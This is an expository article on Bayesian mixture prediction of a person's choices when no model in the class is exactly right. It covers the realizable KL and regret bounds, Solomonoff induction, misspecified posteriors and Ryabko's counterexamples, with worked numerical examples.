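# Bayesian mixture prediction of human behavior when no model in the class is right

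## Predicting a person with a weighted set of models

Bayesian mixture prediction forecasts a sequence one item at a time. The predictor holds a set of models, each of which gives probabilities for the next item. It takes a weighted average of those probabilities, and after each item it shifts weight towards the models that gave that item a higher probability. The sequence might be stock prices, the letters of a text, or one person's choices, such as whether to answer a message, which of two jobs to take, or which word to type next. In work on imitation, that person is called the demonstrator, and an imitator is a system that acts by sampling from its prediction of what the demonstrator would choose.

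The method has strong guarantees, but the best-known ones assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is demanding when the demonstrator is a person. How much goes wrong when this assumption fails depends on how the guarantee works and on which models a computer can feasibly consider.

### The mixture and its update rule

Let $x_t$ be the person's choice at step $t$, out of a finite set of options. The history $x_{<t}$ is what came before: earlier choices and, where they matter, the circumstances in which the person made them. A model $\nu$ is a rule that turns any history into a probability for each option, $\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Multiplying these along the sequence gives the model's probability for a whole run of $n$ choices, $\nu(x_{1:n})$. The model class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that the predictor considers, and each model starts with a prior weight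 $w_\nu > 0$, with all the weights adding up to 1. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, defines the mixture $\xi$ as the weighted sum

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(x_{1:n}).$$

The forecast for the next choice is the ratio $\xi(x_{1:t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. A little algebra turns it into an average of the models' own forecasts, with weights that change as choices come in:

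$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu(x_{<t})\, \nu(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w_\nu(x_{1:t}) = w_\nu(x_{<t})\, \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The changing weight $w_\nu(x_{<t})$ is the posterior weight, and the second equation is Bayes' rule. A model gains weight exactly when it gave the actual choice more probability than the average did.

Suppose there are two models of how someone answers a recurring yes-or-no question. One always gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the other 0.7, and both start with weight 0.5. The mixture's first forecast for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The person answers "yes". The first model's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.36 and the second's 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.55 = 0.64, so the next forecast for "yes" is 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.59. One answer changes the forecast only slightly, but after a hundred answers, 70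 of them "yes", the odds are about 96 million to one in favor of the second model.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same rule to a demonstrator who acts in a changing environment. The models predict only the demonstrator's actions, without modeling the environment. Their weights change only at steps where the demonstrator, not the imitator, picked the action.

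### Log loss, KL divergence and the realizable guarantee

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to what happened, measured in nats. In the example, the mixture's loss on the first "yes" was $-\ln 0.55 \approx 0.60$ nats, compared with 0.36 for the better model and 0.92 for the worse one.

Some of that loss comes from the person's own unpredictability, and no forecaster can avoid it. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) isolates the rest. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Write $\mu$ for the person's true probabilities. The KL error of the mixture at step $t$ is then

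$$d_t = \sum_{x_t} \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

If the person says "yes" with probability 0.7, the first forecast of 0.55 has a KL error of 0.047 nats. After a "yes" the error falls to 0.026, but a "no" would have lowered the forecast to 0.50 and raised the error to 0.082. The expected error after one answer is about 0.043, so the forecast improves slowly, and only in expectation.

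How large can these errors get in total? Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, uses the name "realizable case" for problems in which the true $\mu$ is itself a member of the class. In that case a bound that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, takes two lines to prove, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, builds his other results on it. First, the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expected errors at the separate steps add up to one expression about the whole sequence:

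$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t] = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

Second, the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $w_\mu \mu(x_{1:n})$. The sum is at least as large as that term, so $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x_{1:n})$, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/w_\mu$, and

$$D_n \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu} \quad \text{for every } n.$$

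The right-hand side does not grow with $n$. With two equally weighted models the total expected error over all time is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A true model with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, one that the predictor all but ignored at the start, costs at most 69 nats. (A similar comparison with any single model holds whatever produced the choices. It gives a regret bound that needs no true model, but that bound limits the loss relative to the best model in the class and not the distance from the truth.)

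Because this total is finite, the forecasts must become good. Hutter shows that the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for an option differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)/\varepsilon^2$. For a weight of $2^{-100}$ and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound is about 6,900 steps. If the person is fully deterministic, the mixture makes at most 100 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess means the mixture gave the actual choice a probability of one half or less, so it at least halves the probability of the whole sequence, which can never fall below $2^{-100}$. If the person's choices are partly random, even the true model makes some wrong guesses, and the mixture's extra wrong guesses grow only with the square root of the true model's total. If the true model makes 10,000 wrong guesses, the mixture makes at most about 1,800 more.

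In this best case, the difference between the mixture's probability and the true one goes to zero for every option, but their ratio need not go to one. In Hutter's example with two models, the probability of one option shrinks as $1/t^3$ under the true model and as $1/t^2$ under the other. As long as that option never occurs, the observed choices barely distinguish the models, and the mixture overstates the option's probability by a factor that grows in proportion to $t$.

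### Solomonoff's class: nearly free and out of reach

Everything above depends on $\mu$ being in the class, so it helps to make the class very large. Solomonoff's idea was to include every model that a computer program can express. Hutter gives each model the weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and the guarantee becomes $D_n \le K(\mu) \ln 2$. The only remaining assumption is that some program, of any length and any running time, computes the person's choice probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, because the known laws of physics are computable. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) is more cautious, noting that the computability of nature is still an assumption and is hard to assess. For predicting a person, though, it is a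 very weak assumption.

The bound can be very large even though its assumptions are weak. If the shortest exact program for a person were a gigabyte long, the guarantee would allow 5.5 billion nats of error. A predictor that gave every yes-or-no question even odds would need at least eight billion questions to accumulate that much error, which is more than three for every second of an eighty-year life.

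The worse problem is that nobody can run this predictor. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program predicts well for every computable sequence. A person could then run it before each choice and pick an option to which it gave a probability of at most one half. Because the program is computable, this person's behavior is computable too, so the program should learn to predict it. But the program loses at least $\ln 2$ nats at every step, so no such program can exist.

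Leonid Levin later enlarged the class to avoid this problem. His version admits "semimeasures", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 and need only be approximable from below by a program. This larger class does contain its own mixture, but that doesn't help much, because forecasting requires dividing one such quantity by another, and the ratio is harder to compute than either part. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), a program exists whose output converges to the right forecast, but no step is guaranteed to be closer than the one before. A forecaster cannot tell how far off the current approximation is. Allowing imaginary machines with access to uncomputable facts does not solve the problem either. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that at the next level of computing power, the best predictor for the enlarged class is again out of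 reach. Sterkenburg points out that any computable approximation gives up the universal reliability that was the reason for wanting the ideal.

### What tractable classes leave out

So a working predictor needs a smaller class. If a computer can calculate the mixture over that class, Putnam's construction shows that the class contains no exact model of someone who consults the forecast and does the opposite. The class also lacks exact models of ordinary people, for more mundane reasons.

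The simplest restriction is finite memory. In *Inferring Markov Chains*, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler define the $k$-th order Markov class, in which the next item depends only on the previous $k$, by a rule that stays the same over time. Consider a runner who trains in two-day blocks. On a free day the runner either rests or starts a block, with equal probability, and after starting one always runs the next day. Every completed streak of running therefore has an even number of days. After 11 straight days of running, the runner is certain to run the next day, but after 12 the probability is one half. A model with a ten-day memory has the same input in both cases, ten runs, so it must give both the same probability of running. Its best prediction is two thirds, which gives a log loss of 0.41 nats on each day when running was certain.

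This habit is an instance of what *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls the even process, which no Markov model of any finite order generates. A model with one hidden fact, whether the runner is in the middle of a block, captures it exactly. A longer memory reduces the error but never removes it. After ten straight running days, which precede about one day in 32, a ten-day model cannot determine whether the runner is in the middle of a block, and the best such model loses 0.0055 nats per day on average. A twenty-day memory cuts the loss to 0.00017, but the model then has over a million probabilities to estimate instead of 1,024. A mixture over every finite memory length does better still. Ryabko reports that its average error per step vanishes for every process whose statistics are stable over time (a stationary process), but this condition does not hold for people, whose statistics drift.

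Researchers disagree about whether human output in general has such long memory. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) measured how much one character of a text reveals about another at a distance, and found that the dependence fades roughly as a power of the distance, whereas a Markov model's fades exponentially. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) questions that measurement, reporting that in its own data the dependence dropped exponentially and almost leveled off after ten characters. The runner's case doesn't depend on this dispute, since one habit with a hidden state is enough to put a person outside the class.

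Limiting the models' running time seems to be a milder restriction. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the demonstrator except that it belongs to a known countable class. One class they suggest is the programs that run in linear time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to the length of their input, which makes their imitator computable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, keep all programs but divide each one's weight by its running time. The KL term in their guarantee then grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, provided that a polynomial-time program can estimate the person's probabilities to within a constant factor. But adding up all the models is slow even when the models are fast. Their predictor takes doubly exponential time to compute, and they prove that polynomial time is not enough.

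A brain does a limited amount of work per second, so a class of linear-time programs may well include one that describes a person, though with an enormous constant factor. A predictor with a deadline cannot run that program, let alone all the others of the same length. In practice it keeps a list of short, quick programs, which is unlikely to include one that fully describes a person.

Economists and psychologists usually predict choices with parametric models, which are formulas with a few adjustable numbers. The oldest treats every choice as a toss of the same biased coin. Laplace used it to predict the sunrise, with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ sunrises in $n$ days, and Ryabko remarks that people still pick such obviously wrong models because they are easy to use. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) measures how far better formulas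 fall short. It divides the reduction in prediction error that a theory achieves over a naive guess by the reduction that the best possible rule achieves from the same information, so a theory that captures everything predictable from that information scores 100%. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and odds, scored 95% at predicting the sums of money that people consider equal in value to a lottery. The best model tested of how people make up "random" sequences scored 24%. These scores depend on the lotteries and facts the experimenters chose, so 95% is not a general grade for cumulative prospect theory. Even so, the theory scored below 100% on a laboratory task far simpler than most decisions people make. In the paper's words, "most sets of models are at least slightly misspecified".

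Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a class correctly specified if some member of it is the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified if none is. A badly chosen prior is a milder problem, because in models with finitely many parameters its influence fades as data accumulate, while the effect of misspecification generally does not. Hutter allows for a class that misses the truth slightly. If it contains a model whose KL divergence from the truth, summed over all time, stays below a constant $c$, the bound holds with $c$ added. A model that is slightly wrong at a steady rate does not meet this condition. The best ten-day model of the runner loses 0.0055 nats per day for as long as the runner keeps running, so the sum eventually passes any constant. With more training logs, the posterior usually concentrates on the model closest to the truth,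 which pins down the best ten-day rule more precisely, but that rule still does not distinguish day 11 from day 12.

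## What the mixture guarantees when every model is wrong

A model that is slightly wrong every day, like the best ten-day model of the runner, breaks the realizable guarantee. A weaker guarantee survives, and it needs no assumption about the person at all. The first step behind the realizable bound works for any model, true or not: $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n})$. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

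$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(x_{1:n}) + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu} \quad \text{for every model } \nu \text{, every sequence and every } n.$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the model's total log loss. Regret is the predictor's total log loss minus that of the best model in the class, so the mixture's regret is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the best model's prior weight. If that weight is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the regret is at most 13.9 nats over a lifetime. Someone who makes a hundred choices a day for eighty years makes about 2.9 million choices, so the average regret is at most about 0.000005 nats per choice.

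The bound holds even for a person who changes habits every week, or who defeats every forecast as in Putnam's argument. The mixture predicts the second person badly, but the bound implies that no model in the class does much better.

### What the bound leaves open

Low regret guarantees good predictions only if some model in the class predicts well. Suppose a person's answers to a recurring question always alternate between "yes" and "no", and the class again consists of two models, one that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and one that always gives it 0.7. Over 1,000 answers, the 0.4 model loses 713.6 nats and the mixture loses 714.3, a regret of only 0.7 nats. Giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time would have lost 693.1 nats, and anyone who noticed the pattern would have lost almost nothing.

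The same gap appears in KL divergence. Ryabko points out that the bound there is the model's own total error plus $\ln(1/w)$. For the best ten-day model of the runner, that total error grows by 20 nats every decade.

The bound also limits only the total, so the whole loss it allows can fall on a single prediction. Suppose that all the models make the same forecasts for ten years, so their weights never change, and then the person gets a job offer from abroad. One model, with weight $2^{-20}$, gives acceptance a probability of one, and all the others give it zero. The mixture therefore gives acceptance a probability of about one in a million. If the person accepts, the mixture loses the full 13.9 nats at once, which the bound allows.

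Such errors can also go unnoticed in an average. Ryabko (2010) notes in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* that average KL error can vanish without the forecasts being good at every step. For example, a predictor could have an error of one nat at every choice whose number is a perfect square and no error at the others. It would make 1,000 errors in the first million choices, so its average error by then would be 0.001 nats and still falling.

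Low regret in log loss does not guarantee low regret under other scoring rules. Suppose someone says "yes" 70% of the time, and two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The second model loses 4.6 nats on every "no", so its average loss is 1.39 nats, against 0.74 for the first. The mixture therefore soon puts almost all its weight on the first model. If it guesses the more likely answer each time, it guesses "no" and is wrong on 70% of the questions, while the second model would have been wrong on 30%. In prediction with expert advice, a related field, researchers avoid this by basing the weights on the loss they care about. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) describes the usual construction, in which each expert's weight falls exponentially with its accumulated loss, which can be its number of wrong guesses.

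### Models with adjustable numbers

The term $\ln(1/w)$ is finite only for a model with positive prior weight. If the prior is spread smoothly over all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, no single coin has positive weight. The mixture is then an integral, and its regret depends on how much prior weight lies close to the best setting. After $n$ choices, settings within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best one have predicted almost equally well. With $d$ adjustable numbers, the prior weight of that neighborhood shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, so the regret is about $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ plus a constant. With five adjustable numbers and a million choices, $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ is about 35 nats.

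The constant depends on the prior. Laplace's rule mixes all coins with equal weight. Its regret against the best coin is 3.3 nats after 700 "yes" answers in 1,000, but 6.9 nats after 1,000 in 1,000. The information theorists Krichevsky and Trofimov add one half to each count where Laplace adds one, which changes the regrets to 3.7 and 4.0 nats. Their rule corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on biases near 0 and 1. According to *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026), a modified Jeffreys prior is the best choice for smooth classes in the long run, even for arbitrary sequences.

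Regret barely rises when the truth lies outside a smooth class. In *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, Feder and Polyanskiy (2021) studied Gaussian distributions with an unknown mean in $d$ dimensions. If the data can be any sequence, the minimum regret can be $d/2$ nats higher than when a model in the class is true. If the data are independent draws from a single distribution, however far outside the class, the extra regret of a predictor they constructed shrinks to zero. The standard Bayesian mixture does not achieve this, and their predictor needs protection against extreme observations.

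Vituri and Feder computed a case with coins whose biases lie between 0.25 and 0.75. For the best possible predictor, the worst-case regret on the thousandth toss is only 0.2% larger when the true coin may have any bias than when its bias must lie in that range. But this regret is again measured relative to the best coin in the class. If the true bias is 0.95, that coin loses 0.14 nats more per toss than a predictor that uses the true bias.

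### Classes too large to list

A class is countable if its members can be put in a list, and each member can then have a positive weight. This is impossible in an uncountable class. The weights sum to one, so at most n models can have a weight of 1/n or more, which means that only countably many can have a positive weight. Smooth classes are also uncountable, but their mixtures still work because neighboring models make similar forecasts. Daniil Ryabko asked what happens without any such structure.

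In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) proves that for any class that contains the truth, some mixture of countably many members achieves the best worst-case average loss possible for any predictor. One example is the class of all fixed sequences in which a third of the answers are "yes". A predictor that always gives "yes" a probability of one third loses 0.64 nats per answer on each of these sequences, and no predictor has a better worst case. Ryabko matches this loss with a mixture of sequences from the class. For each of a growing series of lengths, the mixture includes finitely many sequences, equally weighted, that cover the possible beginnings of that length.

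*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) adds a bound for finite times. Given any predictor, some mixture over the class has an expected total log loss after $n$ choices that exceeds that predictor's by at most $8 \ln n$ nats plus a smaller term, for every true model in the class and every $n$. Over a million choices, $8 \ln n$ is about 111 nats. The proofs show that a good prior exists but don't give a general method for finding one.

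The result fails when the truth may lie outside the class. Ryabko constructs a class for which every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows linearly on some data, while another predictor has an average regret of zero on all data. The class has one model for each infinite sequence of "yes" and "no" answers in which a third are "yes". As long as the person's answers match the sequence, its model gives "yes" a probability of one third and "no" two thirds. After the first mismatch, the model gives a different answer, "maybe", probability one from then on.

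Now let a person follow one script exactly. No model is true, since the person's answers are fixed in advance and the models treat them as random. The model attached to that script still does reasonably well, at 0.64 nats per answer. A plain coin with a bias of one third does equally well without containing any script, but it is not in the class. (The predictor with no average regret is this coin mixed with two simple safeguards for other kinds of data.)

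Whatever its prior, a Bayesian mixture over the class loses twice as much on a typical script as the models that match it. After $n$ answers, only models whose scripts begin with those answers have any weight left. There are about $e^{0.64n}$ such beginnings, so the matching models typically started with a combined weight of about $e^{-0.64n}$. The mixture therefore loses 0.64 nats per answer because it doesn't know the script, in addition to the 0.64 that the matching models lose. The total of 1.27 is worse than the 1.10 nats from giving all three answers equal probability. In a smooth class, the added loss grows only logarithmically because the prior weight near the best model shrinks like a power of $n$, but here the weight shrinks exponentially, which adds a fixed loss per answer. Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining the models also fail on this class, because the models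 already give the observed answers so little probability that there is no room for a further penalty.

Some classes are so rich that no predictor can do as well as their best member on every sequence. Ryabko shows this for the class of all stationary processes. For any sequence of yes-or-no answers, some stationary model loses only 0.41 nats per answer. It has a hidden counter that goes up by one with probability two thirds and otherwise returns to zero, and when the counter is at $k$, the model outputs the $k$-th answer of the sequence. But every predictor loses at least 0.69 nats per answer on some sequence. For the class of finite-memory models of all memory lengths, however, some mixture has average regret that goes to zero whatever the person does.

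Computer programs form a countable class because each is a finite string of symbols. So do formulas whose adjustable numbers a computer stores to finite precision. If a mixture over such models gives each one a positive weight $w$, its total regret against that model is at most $\ln(1/w)$ however many answers it predicts, so the average regret goes to zero. This rules out Ryabko's counterexample, but only in the long run. A program that contains the first million answers of a typical script is about 918,000 bits long. With a prior that halves the weight for every bit, its $\ln(1/w)$ is about 637,000 nats, which is again 0.64 nats for each of the million answers.

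### The cost of a larger class

Ryabko uses the two theorems to argue for choosing a class large enough to contain the truth, even if no predictor can then reach zero error, because combining the models in a smaller class may be useless. Ryabko suggests treating whatever the modeler cannot explain as arbitrary. For example, a modeler might be able to explain when a person replies to messages but not which greeting the person picks. The class would then combine the models of replying with every possible sequence of greetings, and the mixture could give all greetings equal probability. The mixture would get better at forecasting replies but never at forecasting greetings.

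The advice works only if the account of how the person replies is exact. If it is even slightly wrong, the truth is still outside the class, and the modeler has to treat replies as arbitrary too. Treating everything as arbitrary leaves the class of all sequences, where the best worst-case forecast gives every option equal probability. For a person, the only large class that plausibly contains the truth and still permits learning is something like the class of all programs.

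A larger class also makes the prior matter more. In an example from Ryabko, adapted here to work attendance, model $k$ predicts that a person will come to work for $k$ days and then never again. The person never quits, so every model eventually gives probability zero to what happens, and the regret bound guarantees nothing. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the mixture still loses only 8.7 nats in 3,650 days. With weights $2^{-k}$ it loses 2,529 nats, about as much as it would lose by giving even odds every morning.

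Each extra bit of program length adds only 0.69 nats to the regret bound for log loss, but it doubles the number of programs to run. There are about a million programs of 20 bits and about $10^{30}$ of 100 bits, so a large class becomes impractical to run long before the regret bound becomes too large.

One reason to enlarge the class is that a larger class may have a better best member. Ryabko's counterexample is a weaker reason, because any class that a computer can run is countable. A new model with prior weight $w$ is worth adding if it saves more than $\ln(1/w)$ nats over the period of interest and there is time to run it. The model with one hidden fact about the runner's training blocks is exact and takes almost no computing time. If its prior weight is $2^{-20}$, it must save 13.9 nats, which it does against the best ten-day model within about 2,500 days, or seven years. For a person's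 behavior as a whole, adding models can reduce the best member's error but is unlikely to remove it.

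## The closest model in the class

If every model in the class has some error and choices are independent, the posterior weight concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the person's true probabilities. The same holds in many cases where choices depend on history, and the proof for a finite class is short.

### Why the weight collects on one model

Suppose a person's choices are independent draws from one distribution $\mu$, and each model $\nu$ gives the same probabilities every time. The closest model, or KL projection, is the member $\nu^*$ of the class that minimizes the KL divergence $D(\mu\|\nu)$. It also has the lowest expected log loss, because a model's expected log loss is $D(\mu\|\nu)$ plus the entropy of the person's choices, which is the same for every model.

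Now compare $\nu^*$ with any rival $\nu$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds between them after $n$ choices are

$$\ln\frac{w_{\nu^*}(x_{1:n})}{w_\nu(x_{1:n})} = \ln\frac{w_{\nu^*}}{w_\nu} + \sum_{t=1}^n \ln\frac{\nu^*(x_t)}{\nu(x_t)}.$$

The terms of the sum are independent and have the same expected value, $\Delta_\nu = D(\mu\|\nu) - D(\mu\|\nu^*)$, which is positive if $\nu^*$ is the only closest model. By the law of large numbers, the average term converges to $\Delta_\nu$ with probability one, so the log-odds of $\nu^*$ against $\nu$ grow like $n\Delta_\nu$ and the odds grow exponentially. The prior only adds a constant to the log-odds, so its effect becomes negligible. Because the class is finite, the total weight of the other models goes to zero and the weight of $\nu^*$ goes to one. The proof doesn't assume that $D(\mu\|\nu^*)$ is zero, so the result holds even when no model in the class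 is right.

For the two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, and a person who says "yes" half the time, the divergences are 0.020 and 0.087 nats. After 100 answers, the expected log-odds are 6.7, or about 800 to 1 in favor of the 0.4 model, which is also false. The odds still depend heavily on chance at this stage. They are about 400,000 to 1 if 45 of the answers are "yes" but only 1.5 to 1 if 55 are, and the 0.7 model is ahead in about 14% of runs. After 1,000 answers, the 0.7 model is ahead in fewer than one run in 2,000.

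Learning has made this predictor worse. Before it saw any answers, it forecast 0.55, with a KL error of 0.005 nats. It ends up at 0.40, where the error is four times as large. One model's forecast is too low and the other's is too high, so an average with two thirds of the weight on 0.4 would be exactly right, but the posterior does not settle on those weights.

Jewson reviews a reading of Bayes' rule that makes sense of this without a true model. Among all ways $q$ of distributing weight over the models, the posterior is the one that minimizes

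$$\sum_\nu q(\nu)\,\bigl(-\ln \nu(x_{1:n})\bigr) + \sum_\nu q(\nu) \ln\frac{q(\nu)}{w_\nu}.$$

The first sum is the models' total log loss so far, averaged with weights $q$. The second is the KL divergence of $q$ from the prior. Differences in the first sum grow in proportion to $n$, while putting all the weight on one model $\nu$ adds at most $\ln(1/w_\nu)$ to the second. On this reading, the posterior is a reasonable way to find which single models have had low log loss, but not which average of models would forecast best.

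### Zeros and very small probabilities

The model closest in KL divergence can differ from the one whose probabilities are numerically closest, because log loss is large when something happens that a model gave a small probability. Suppose someone misses 5% of workdays, and two models give absence probabilities of 0.001 and 0.11. The first is off by 0.049 and the second by 0.06, but their divergences are 0.148 and 0.023 nats, so the weight goes to the second.

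A model's log loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to something that then happens. Suppose someone comes to work on 999 mornings out of 1,000. One model gives attendance a probability of one, and another gives it even odds. On the first absence, Bayes' rule multiplies the first model's weight by zero, and the weight stays at zero however well the model predicts afterward. From then on the mixture gives attendance even odds every morning, although always guessing "present" would be right 99.9% of the time. If every model gives zero probability to what happens, so does the mixture, and the update divides by zero. Both problems can be avoided if every model gives every option at least a small probability. If the first model gave absence a probability of 0.001, its loss would be 0.001 nats on each morning the person attends and 6.9 nats on each absence, which is much less on average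 than the loss from even odds.

A floor doesn't remove the sensitivity, though. Jewson notes that removing one outlier or slightly changing a model's tails can change the inference completely, because log loss goes to infinity as a probability goes to zero. Suppose one model gives absence a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in ten. After 100 mornings with a single absence, the odds are about 3 to 1 for the second model. Without that morning, they would be about 34,000 to 1 for the first.

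### From a finite list to general classes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the restriction to a finite list. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of closest models, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier and which may contain more than one model. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without requiring a correct model. For exponential models, which include coins with an adjustable bias, mild assumptions are enough for this convergence.

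Those classes can have a few adjustable numbers. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, treated classes that no finite set of numbers can describe, such as all curves of a certain smoothness. Their theorem concerns independent observations and has four main conditions:

- A closest model $p^*$ exists, and its divergence from the truth is finite. This rules out the case in which every model gives zero to something that happens.
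- For every other model $p$, the expected value of the ratio $p/p^*$ under the true distribution is finite.
- The prior puts enough weight near $p^*$, at least $e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$ for some constant $L$, on models whose divergence from the truth exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon_n^2$. (A similar limit applies to the average squared log ratio.)
- The class is not too rich. At each distance beyond $\varepsilon_n$ from $p^*$, at most $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ groups of models cover it, and the data can tell each group apart from $p^*$.

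The posterior weight on models further from $p^*$ than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon_n$ then goes to zero. The sequence $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, and the faster it can shrink, the faster the posterior converges.

The proof gets harder at the last condition when no model in the class is right, and the two coins show why. Each "yes" multiplies the 0.7 model's odds against the 0.4 model by 1.75, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.5. If the 0.4 model were true, the expected factor would be exactly 1. For a person who says "yes" half the time, it is 1.125, so the expected odds for the worse model grow by 12.5% per answer. Starting from even odds, they reach about 130,000 after 100 answers. In a typical run the odds shrink to about 1 in 800, but a few runs with unusually many "yes" answers account for most of the expectation.

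Kleijn and van der Vaart get around this by raising the factor to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before taking the expectation. If the result is below 1, its $n$-th power bounds the chance that the worse model is ahead after $n$ answers. A power of one half always works when the closest model is true, but here it gives 1.015, which is too large to give a useful bound. A power of 0.17 gives 0.9943, so the chance that the 0.7 model is ahead after 1,000 answers is at most 0.0034. This bound is cruder than the direct calculation, but it remains useful when there are many rivals. With a million rivals, each as far behind as this one, the bounds add up to more than one until about 2,400 answers, and to less than one in a million after 5,000. An infinite class needs the grouping in the fourth condition, because otherwise some rival might always be ahead by chance.

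These difficulties shrink if the class is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that a convex class has at most one closest model, apart from differences on events that never happen. The expected ratio $p/p^*$ is then at most 1. The two coins do not form a convex class, but adding all their averages gives every coin with a bias between 0.4 and 0.7, including the true one.

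A false class can also contain a model that gets the important part right. In regression, a model uses a curve to predict a number from the circumstances, such as hours of sleep from bedtime, and usually treats the errors as normally distributed. Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude that the posterior can still converge to the true curve when the errors are not normal.

### Choices that depend on history

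People's choices depend on their earlier choices, so the terms in the log-odds are no longer independent. The natural measure of distance is then a rate, the KL error per choice in the long run:

$$h(\nu) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\nu(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

For the best ten-day model of the runner, $h$ is 0.0055 nats per day.

The earlier proof works for a finite class if we first subtract from each term its expected value given the history. If the log ratios are bounded, the average of the remainders converges to zero by a law of large numbers for dependent sequences. The weight therefore concentrates on a model whose average KL error stays below every other model's by a fixed margin. The person's habits need not be stable for this to hold, but if they keep changing, there may be no such model.

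Even a single change in behavior can leave the mixture favoring the worse model for hundreds of answers. Suppose the person who says "yes" half the time switches to 70% after 1,000 answers. By then the expected log-odds are 67 in favor of the 0.4 model. Although the 0.7 model is now exactly right, it takes about 360 more answers for the expected log-odds to return to zero.

Infinite classes with dependent data are much harder. A widely cited 2009 paper by the statistician Cosma Shalizi gives theorems on whether, and how fast, the posterior concentrates on the models with the lowest $h$. In *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, Mildner (2026) found that the proofs of Theorems 2 to 6 in that paper are wrong. For example, one step treats a set of well-behaved models as fixed when it depends on the data. Mildner suspects that the stated assumptions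 are too weak for the convergence theorem, and gives a counterexample to the theorem on the speed of convergence.

The counterexample uses a fair coin and a class containing every bias $\theta$ from 1/4 to 3/4. The truth is therefore in the class, but the prior density is proportional to $\exp(-|\theta - 1/2|^{-m})$ with $m > 2$, which is extremely small near one half. The posterior weight of the biases whose divergence from the fair coin is below $n^{-2/m}$ goes to zero, although the 2009 theorem implies that the posterior should concentrate on them. With $m = 4$, the posterior is still concentrated near a bias of 0.4 or 0.6 after a million tosses. It does eventually converge to one half, but much later than the theorem implies.

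Mildner also proves a replacement, which covers ordinary Bayesian updating with dependent data and classes of any size. It assumes that the rate $h$ exists and that, for almost every model, the average extra log loss along the actual history settles at or below $h$. It also assumes that, outside an exponentially small part of the prior, few models do much better than their own $h$ by luck. Then, with probability one, the posterior weight of any set of models whose rates all exceed the lowest rate by a fixed amount goes to zero. If one model has the lowest rate and every model outside its neighborhood is worse by a fixed amount, the posterior converges to that model.

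The first of these conditions holds when averages over one long history match expected values, which is a standard assumption for stable processes. This assumption is plausible for a runner's training over a few years. But over a whole life, in which a person changes jobs, partners and opinions, the rate $h$ may not exist.

### Ties

Two models can be equally close. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a harmless case in which the models differ only about events that never occur. The models make the same forecasts for the events that do occur, so no data can distinguish them.

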